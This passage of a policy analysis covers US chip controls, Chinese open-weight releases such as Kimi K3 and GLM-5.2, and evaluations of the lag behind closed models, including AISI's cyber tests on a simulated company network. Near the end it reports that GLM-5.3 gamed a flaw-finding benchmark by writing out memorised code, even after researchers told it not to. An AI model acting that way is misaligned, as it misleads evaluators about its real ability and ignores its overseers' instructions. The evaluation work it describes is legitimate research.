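The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered renting all along. But it had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not yet passed it in November.

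Suppliers and lenders reacted at once. Reuters, in The Business Times, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. It also cites reports that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that lenders delayed or reconsidered loans for data centres used by ByteDance and Alibaba, including a $6.6 billion loan.

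Some of the chips may now go to American customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute tracks the rental market, as saying that Asian providers were trying to place spare capacity in the United States. The rent for one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The rule probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since by Jain's figures the price had already started to drop in October. But if Chinese customers' chips do go to American laboratories, the rule will widen the gap in computing power both by reducing China's supply and by increasing America's.

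### Late models from Z.AI and Moonshot

The best evidence so far that these measures slow Chinese developers is the Reuters report in The Business Times, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One source said this was partly because of better defences against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same source said the new computing rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

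Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations said the company expected releases to be 12 months or more apart if it lost all overseas compute, and that capacity within China couldn't replace it. The person estimated that Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

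Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, until about 17 February 2027. Z.AI missed its date in November, when the rule had barely begun, so a loss of rented computing under the rule can't have been the cause. If the source is right, the missed date is evidence about distillation defences. The later delays at both companies are forecasts, and the one for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of foreign computing, which will not happen if BIS grants licences or Chinese customers find other suppliers.

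It is also too early to know whether this is a single interruption or a lasting slowdown. If Moonshot loses six months while it moves to other chips and then returns to its old pace, it will stay six months further behind than it would have been. If each comparable advance takes 12 months instead of six, the company will fall another six months behind every year. The interval between Kimi K4 and its successor would therefore be more informative than K4's release date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* predicts that the gap between Chinese and American models will widen by a few months.

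### The argument that chip controls will fail

Critics of the controls have considerable evidence that Chinese developers can adapt. DeepSeek told investors it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* describes companies trying to reserve foreign computing before the November rule and traders stockpiling restricted chips. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200 chips in October despite being on a US export blacklist. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe. The rule is worldwide, but a developer might rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. The developer could not readily combine these chips for one large training run, but it could use each group for experiments or to produce training data.

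These methods are much better suited to supplying thousands of chips than hundreds of thousands. One smuggling network handled $160 million worth of chips, a small sum beside the $6.6 billion loan that a single data-centre operator sought. Enforcement has also had an effect. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits, according to 80,000 Hours.

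Scarcity can also make developers more efficient. Liang argued that American companies take costs less seriously because they can afford to. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says it performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. If outside tests confirm this, Z.AI will have recovered part of what it lost through the delay to GLM-5.5. But a more efficient technique helps a follower overtake the leaders only while they lack it. Once Chinese developers publish a better method, an American laboratory can use it on many more chips.

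The critics' most important argument is that American restrictions give China's companies and government a reason to pay for domestic chips even while those chips are worse. Liang reportedly said the restrictions had sped up work on alternatives, and TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that he said Huawei could free DeepSeek from Nvidia within a year. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he expected the first Huawei training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips so that Chinese developers stay with American technology, a policy Nvidia would profit from.

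Even if Huawei designs a chip that can train a frontier model, it will have to make enough of them to end the shortage Liang described. Since 2019, the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Chinese-made memory is also scarce, and 80,000 Hours says Huawei used it in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Nvidia's chips are also improving. According to specifications reported by Tom's Hardware, one of its new Rubin chips performs about 17 to 25 times as many low-precision operations a second as Huawei's forthcoming 950DT.

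Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepts that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking but thinks the years before it catches up are valuable. The evidence so far suggests that restricting chips has slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, and the policy will probably become less effective as Chinese production grows. Gupta said in 2025 that leading models trained on Huawei chips were "just a question of time". Liang's estimate that the shortage will last at least three years gives a rough idea of how long that could take.

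### Restricting chips and withholding weights

Even if chip controls succeeded, that would not show that withholding weights works. The controls slow developers who have to train a model, but someone who steals or downloads the weights skips training and needs far fewer chips. Kimi K3's 1,400 GB of weights would fit in the memory of 18 H100s, at 80 GB each, and BIS lets a Chinese company rent about 750. If an American laboratory published its best model, every Chinese competitor would get the result of hundreds of millions of chip-hours, and no limit on rented chips would make much difference.

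Withholding weights could still be useful even if chip controls failed. ByteDance or Moonshot might get enough chips despite the rules, but a small criminal group could not pay for a frontier training run even if Nvidia were free to sell to it. Withholding weights can keep a model from such a group until someone else publishes a substitute.

Restricting chips and withholding weights can reinforce each other. If a shortage of chips delays the first rival able to build a substitute, the original developer gains more time by keeping its weights private. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with a control on the weights of advanced models, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, when it tightened the limits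 on computing.

Limits on computing power also do not restrict what a developer does with a finished model. A Chinese company that finishes training a model six months late can still publish the weights that same day.

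## Open releases by competitors in other countries

When a Chinese developer publishes a strong model, an American company that withheld a similar one loses most of the benefit of withholding it. Anyone can download the Chinese model, including people who could never have stolen, distilled or paid to train one. The argument that withholding is futile now relies mainly on such releases, because the US government could forbid an American company to publish but has no such power over a company in Beijing or Hangzhou.

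The United States has no working control on published weights either. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, covered advanced closed models but exempted weights already public. It cites two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who concluded that uploading a model to the hosting site Hugging Face counts as publication under US law, so American regulators find it hard to stop Chinese models from spreading. Congress could still order American hosting sites and cloud companies to drop those models. That would deter casual users, but copies would stay online elsewhere.

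### The releases from R1 to Kimi K3

Open releases from China have continued, as Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, even though people have been predicting since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 that Beijing would end them.

| Model | Developer | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Public weights |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | June 2026 | Public weights |
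| V4 | DeepSeek | By July 2026 | Public weights |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | Hosted service from 16 July, public weights from 27 July |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | By August 2026 | Public weights |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | August 2026 | Security partners first, then public weights |
| Latest Qwen flagship | Alibaba | By November 2026 | No public weights |

Moonshot's K3 caused the most alarm in Washington. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times called it only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 was available only through a hosted service for eleven days before Moonshot uploaded the weights, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

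Developers can attach conditions to the weights they publish. Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to the two developers' largest models. A cloud company with a reputation to protect will probably pay, but a criminal running a private copy can ignore the terms.

### Running a model the size of K3

Downloading K3 is much easier than running it. Webster says the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to operate at full capacity. In an interview with Cheung and Wang, a senior engineer at Z.AI used this point to defend publishing models, arguing that most people lack the computing power to use them on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which does have it, already has better models.

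The engineer's employer publishes such models, and he does not account for rented hardware. K3's weights fit in the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, so three servers with eight chips each would hold them and leave some room for processing requests. At $2 an hour per chip, the servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. Most hobbyists could not afford a month, but a successful criminal group could, and anybody who needs the model for only an afternoon could afford to rent the servers for that long.

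Most users of an open-weight model will never handle the weights. Any cloud company can run the model and sell access to it, and competition pushes prices down. In July DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for the smaller "flash" version of V4, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. These providers can keep records and refuse requests, as a closed developer can, so their customers lose some of the freedom that makes open weights hard to control. But a customer refused by one provider can try another, and a user who runs the model privately needs no one's approval.

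Even a well-equipped attacker needs skill. Webster points out that an expert security team with a lot of computing power was directing Anthropic's Mythos model when it found long-hidden software flaws. K3's size therefore limits private misuse by lone amateurs much more than misuse by organised groups. Smaller open models are easier to run. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

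### Why Chinese developers publish

Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said the success of R1 persuaded the company's leaders that they could win fame by publishing a model and still earn money by hosting it. In his interview with Cheung and Wang, he compared this to making a cake bigger before eating any of it. Z.AI also had to be open to enter the American market, he said, because customers there "just don't accept your API", meaning a service run by a Chinese company.

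Publishing the weights gets around that distrust because customers can run the model without sending data to China. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service and told Reuters it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Outside providers also supply their own chips, which helps a developer that, as Webster notes, has too few to serve every customer while training its next model.

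Developers can make money from the services around a free model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, with companies giving away the weights and selling the rest of the system. The strategy suits Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, better than a start-up with little else to sell.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage open releases. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a US congressional commission, describes how wide adoption of Chinese models leads outside developers to improve them, which attracts more users. This partly makes up for China's lack of computing power. Cheung and Wang add that domestic chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model, and that banks, ministries and the army can run the model offline on secret data without fear that a supplier will cut them off.

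Open releases can also serve China's foreign policy. Zhang Huibin has argued that countries adopting Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries better access to AI.

Several of these motives depend on China being behind. A company with the world's best model and plenty of chips would have less need to attract attention by giving its work away, and would lose more revenue by doing so. Even then, distrust of Chinese services and the government's wish for influence abroad might persist. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) judges that state support played a substantial part in the growth of open models, but sees "no guarantee it will continue".

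### Whether the releases will continue

Commercial interests have already led companies to change their minds about publishing weights. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, and then withheld those of its next flagship. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to publish in full, while its managers cared more about revenue from hosting. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. In the United States, Meta has moved towards closed models since it published the Llama series, although its Muse Glimmer is open-weight.

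The government's position is also less settled than its encouragement suggests. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, a line that American commentators quoted widely. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in the same speech he also asked for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

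On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights of any model that:

- took at least 10^26 operations to train,
- has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

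The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so no released Chinese model was thought to reach the compute limit. But four, including K3, exceeded the limit on parameters. The results differ because these models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and only the parameters in use count towards training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion for each token. To reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would need to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as it used for the Qwen generation behind s1.

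The draft would restrict publication less than those limits suggest. It exempts weights that are already public, so K3 would stay available. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that it also excludes hosted services. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government plans simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for new open-source exports. If licences are automatic, most releases will probably go ahead. But the ministry would have a formal opportunity to stop a release, and its spokesperson has already expressed concern about malicious groups attacking infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

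Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with China's Commerce Ministry since 16 October. A week later, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that companies register so that officials know what they are exporting, and that registration is separate from an export licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says that which activities companies must register is still unsettled. Consultation on the wider draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December.

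It is less certain that somebody will always publish than one might expect from the number of Chinese developers, because they all answer to the same government. Suppose five Chinese companies can match a withheld model and each has an independent 50% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If there is also a 30% chance that the government forbids the release, the chance falls to about 68%, and no number of additional Chinese companies can raise it above 70%.

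The 30% figure is only an illustration, and the real chance probably varies with the capability. Beijing has little reason to stop companies publishing a model that writes better advertisements, but more reason to stop one that could help criminals attack Chinese power stations. Webster thinks a serious cyber or biological threat could lead to a clampdown. He doubts that fear of domestic dissidents would, because surveillance in China is already so thorough. Chinese experts told him that American developers will probably encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a comparable Chinese release.

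Chinese developers have begun to hold back some cyber capabilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced them in its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, said that leaving offensive material out of the training data makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate the risk. If this practice spreads, Chinese companies could keep publishing strong general models while the most dangerous capabilities become harder to find in them. Those models would then be poor substitutes for a withheld model in the cases where withholding matters most.

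### The American debate after K3

American companies were already using Chinese models heavily when K3 appeared. A November report from two House committees found that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens Americans requested in August through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) adds that this figure leaves out companies running models on their own machines. Price was a large part of the appeal, since American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The Economist reported that Anthropic's Fable was unavailable worldwide for three weeks after the US government tried to limit it to American citizens, and that this also encouraged companies to try open alternatives.

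After K3's release, officials considered discouraging the use of Chinese models through regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. The Week's *AI* describes a 2025 idea to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

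Dean Ball predicted that the White House might deliberately create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Such a policy could help his employer, OpenAI, which competes with those models. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure start-up Particle, complained that regulation would be "great for Anthropic" because companies like his would have to buy its models instead.

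In July a coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that limiting access to open-weight models "wouldn’t stop their proliferation" but would weaken American start-ups. They were right that an American ban could not remove K3 from the rest of the world, and the limits would plausibly hurt them, given the difference in price. But they were objecting to limits on models that anyone could already download, so their argument does not show that an American developer gains nothing by withholding a model that has no open substitute.

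Other critics worried more about market leadership. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that American rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them. At the Hudson Institute, Hsu argued that overly broad restrictions push developers abroad towards Chinese models and chips, though he accepted targeted controls on frontier capabilities. An August article in Just Security conceded that export controls "may buy time" but denied that they could still decide which country leads. A government could accept all three arguments and still withhold a dangerous model for six months to keep it from criminals, because the risk of misuse is separate from the risk of losing customers abroad.

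The administration did much less than its early statements had suggested. In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some Chinese technology companies were certain to be added to the Entity List. By mid-October, no open-weight developer had been added in response to the distillation claims, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou described a narrower policy of purchasing bans, technical defences and support for American open models. In November, Reuters reported that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. Officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

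The House committees' report, released on 21 November, recommended tightening chip controls, acting against distillation and building up American open-weight models. Better American models could reduce dependence on China, but they would not slow the spread of capabilities, because they would add more public weights. At the start of December, Americans could still lawfully download and use Chinese models, and China required registration but had no final rule on licensing weights.

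### An international agreement

The United States and China could together prevent most of the spread of capabilities through open releases, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and American companies make most of the other models near the frontier. Developers in France, South Korea and elsewhere also publish weights, so their governments would have to join the effort if those developers came close to the capabilities in question.

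Breaches would be easy to detect because weights released to the public are visible to everyone, whereas a government can hide a training run. But discovery would come too late to undo the release. Penalties could discourage the next one, although a government might claim that thieves or a disobedient employee had published the files.

The two countries' conflicting interests are a greater obstacle. China gains influence and technical help from open models, while American companies would sell more if Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights. The Chinese government would see an American proposal to stop all open releases near the frontier as protection for OpenAI and Anthropic. China's Commerce Ministry has already described American complaints about distillation that way.

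A narrower agreement on dangerous capabilities would have more support among Chinese experts. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal from Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers could release basic models after filing with regulators, but frontier models would need a security review, and those that bear on national security would generally stay closed. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, would ban publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests before release overlaps with much of what they propose. The governments would still have to agree on what to test for and which results should prevent publication.

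The talks reported from Chengdu in July had not come close to this. Chinese officials made no firm promise even about distillation, and such a promise would have covered only how Chinese companies obtain their training data, not whether they could publish the resulting models.

The Chinese government could also restrict dangerous releases without an agreement with the United States. Webster thinks officials might worry about attacks on Chinese systems, or about damage to China's reputation if a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad. But he expects them to consider other remedies before restricting releases, such as removing dangerous material from training data, so a serious incident might not end open releases.

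## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

As long as Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, the time gained by withholding weights depends on how far those models trail closed ones. Estimates of this lag made in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Researchers tested different skills and calculated the lag in different ways.

A researcher can measure the lag by picking a test score and counting the time between the releases of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026), the programmer yaroslavvb did this with Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the first closed model to score that high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had come out 3.4 months earlier. The same method gives lags of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek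 V4 Pro in April 2026.

Comparing scores on a single day gives another measure of the gap. When GLM-5.2 scored 51, the best closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60, so open-weight models were nine points behind. The lag of 3.4 months does not show how long they will take to gain those nine points, because researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. If Chinese developers lose access to chips or to American models' outputs, the next lag could be longer.

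### How eight points became four months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model scored on average eight points below the best closed one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The frontier had been rising by about 15 points a year, so that gap equals about 6.4 months of progress, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months.

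Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times, each time on a random resample of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, so a model that is probably a little worse can pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 months estimated from the points.

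A tolerant rule can take months off the measured lag of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026. K2.6 scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. Under the strict rule, it was therefore at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range around its score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both Gemini 3 Pro's score and the 156.6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then only two months old. Overlapping ranges alone don't establish that K2.6 matched either model under the tolerant rule, because Epoch AI compares the two models within each recalculation.

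Epoch AI also repeats the comparison for every day of the period. Until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, the lag grows by a day each day, so the average is longer than the lag on release days. The figures from yaroslavvb cover only release days, which is one reason they are so low.

A similar gap in points can represent very different lengths of time. Epoch AI compared the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In October 2025 it had compared a seven-point gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were released less than four months apart. When the leaders improve quickly, a follower can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability. This may have happened in late 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April, and by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of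 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At that pace, a follower six months behind would trail by about 13 points, although Epoch AI revises its scores between editions, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

### The published estimates

Two government bodies also published estimates of the gap in July 2026. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. In October, Epoch AI added a separate index for cyber skills, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place GLM-5.3.

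| Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (history) | Epoch AI's first study of the question | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| Spring 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
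| July 2026 | AISI, cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months, by release dates |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4 months, by release dates |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, photographs of IKEA furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

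CAISI, which did not state its results in months, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On cyber tasks, it judged the model similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and AISI found the same on its own short cyber tasks. The two institutes used different tests, so their agreement makes the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 more credible.

CAISI's evaluation also covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did about as well as GLM-5.2 on software tasks but probably worse on hacking puzzles. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. The assessment didn't give a lag in months either, and CAISI warned that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

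Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks since 2025. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months, so the small change means little. Across the 17 public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Barry's result for August's GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range for the April and June models, though the two used different tests.

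In November 2026 the press put the gap at up to nine months, which was a journalist's estimate and not a measurement. The nearest measurements are eight to ten months on private benchmarks, from half a year earlier, and Barry's six to seven months for cyber skills. Nine months is plausible for some kinds of work, but the estimate does not show that the gap had grown since the summer.

### AISI's evaluation of July 2026

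AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, its two candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It first gave them 70 short tasks in fields such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen suited a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI chose the tasks from a set of 96 so it could compare the results with older ones. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model matched the same closed models as it had on the 70.

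The second part was a simulated company network that AISI calls "The Last Ones". To take it over, a model has to complete 32 steps in order, moving through about 20 machines in four sections of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Match on the 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
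| Progress through the network | As far as Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Less far than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full network run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI's "4 to 7 months" is not a margin of error but a combination of two results for GLM-5.2, a lag of about four months on short tasks and almost seven on the network attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the network attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the network comparison as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks. However, the finding that GLM-5.2 kept up on expert-level short tasks depends on only eight tasks.

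A network run with either Opus model cost about $85, enough for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra runs help when a model solves a task occasionally, but not when the task includes a step it can never complete, so V4 Pro's low price only partly makes up for its weaker performance. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so other users' costs may differ.

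The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-guarded company. AISI also warned against applying the results to other skills, or assuming that open-weight developers would repeat the sudden improvement seen in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that improvement.

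### Why the true lag may be longer

The most common worry is that benchmark questions spread across the web and end up in training data, so a model gets credit for working out an answer it has memorized. The security company Irregular found signs of this when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model repeatedly wrote out memorized code even when the researchers told it not to. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so memorization inflates the scores of both open-weight and closed models, and it shortens the measured lag only if open-weight models benefit more.

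Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The lag is four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the private tests cover different subjects and some had partly leaked.

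CAISI's software results show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 passed 75% of the test cases and GPT-5.5 passed 81%. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 passed 42% and GPT-5.5 passed 78%. GPT-5.5's odds of passing were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public benchmark and 5 times on the private one. Z.AI had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench may require skills that GLM-5.2 lacks. Even so, writing a new program for a customer is more like PortBench than like a benchmark whose answers are on the web.

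Easy tests have a similar effect. GLM-5.2 scored 98% on one of CAISI's mathematics competitions and Mythos Preview scored 95%, a difference within the margin of error. When both models answer nearly every question correctly, the test cannot measure how much better one of them may be.

Release dates can also hide part of the lead. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and it excludes models with too few public benchmark results. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Omitting such models matters a good deal to the futility argument, because that argument is about the models developers hold back.

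The lag is measured to the day somebody uploads the open model's files, even if the model is too large for a home computer. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag for models that run on gaming graphics cards is a better guide for someone who wants to run a model at home. The ordinary lag is the better measure for a company or a criminal group that can rent servers.

### Why the true lag may be shorter

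Researchers may also fail to get the best out of an open-weight model. AISI did not tune its prompts or software specifically for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a short prompt that Z.AI supplies, which does little more than tell the model how to format its answer. On a test where the leaders are a few points apart, a change of that size could add months to the estimated lag.

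In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that the biggest differences in his company's tests came from adding software that selects the relevant code and directs the model to likely weak points, rather than from changing models. Attackers can build such software around an open-weight model and keep improving the software after the model is released. Researchers who measure the lag in the first weeks after release therefore miss some of what the model will eventually do.

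Researchers who want to keep a benchmark private often avoid sending its questions to a Chinese developer. They run the model on another company's servers instead, where a small setup error can make it perform worse. This might explain some of the longer lag on private tests. To guard against such errors, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.AI's published scores.

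Luck makes the measured lag between closed and open models slightly too long. The first model to reach a given score is often one that got lucky on the test, and benchmark operators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to get a lucky score early.

The gap is also smaller for attackers than the capability tests suggest. CAISI ran the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do, but the public cannot buy them in that state. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. For someone whose requests a closed service would block, an open-weight model could already be more useful than whatever the service still allows.

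These errors don't simply cancel. Leaked tests and public tuning mainly affect comparisons of general ability, where they could plausibly hide several months of the gap. Weak setups and safeguards matter more for cyber skills, because an attacker will work to get round both.

### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

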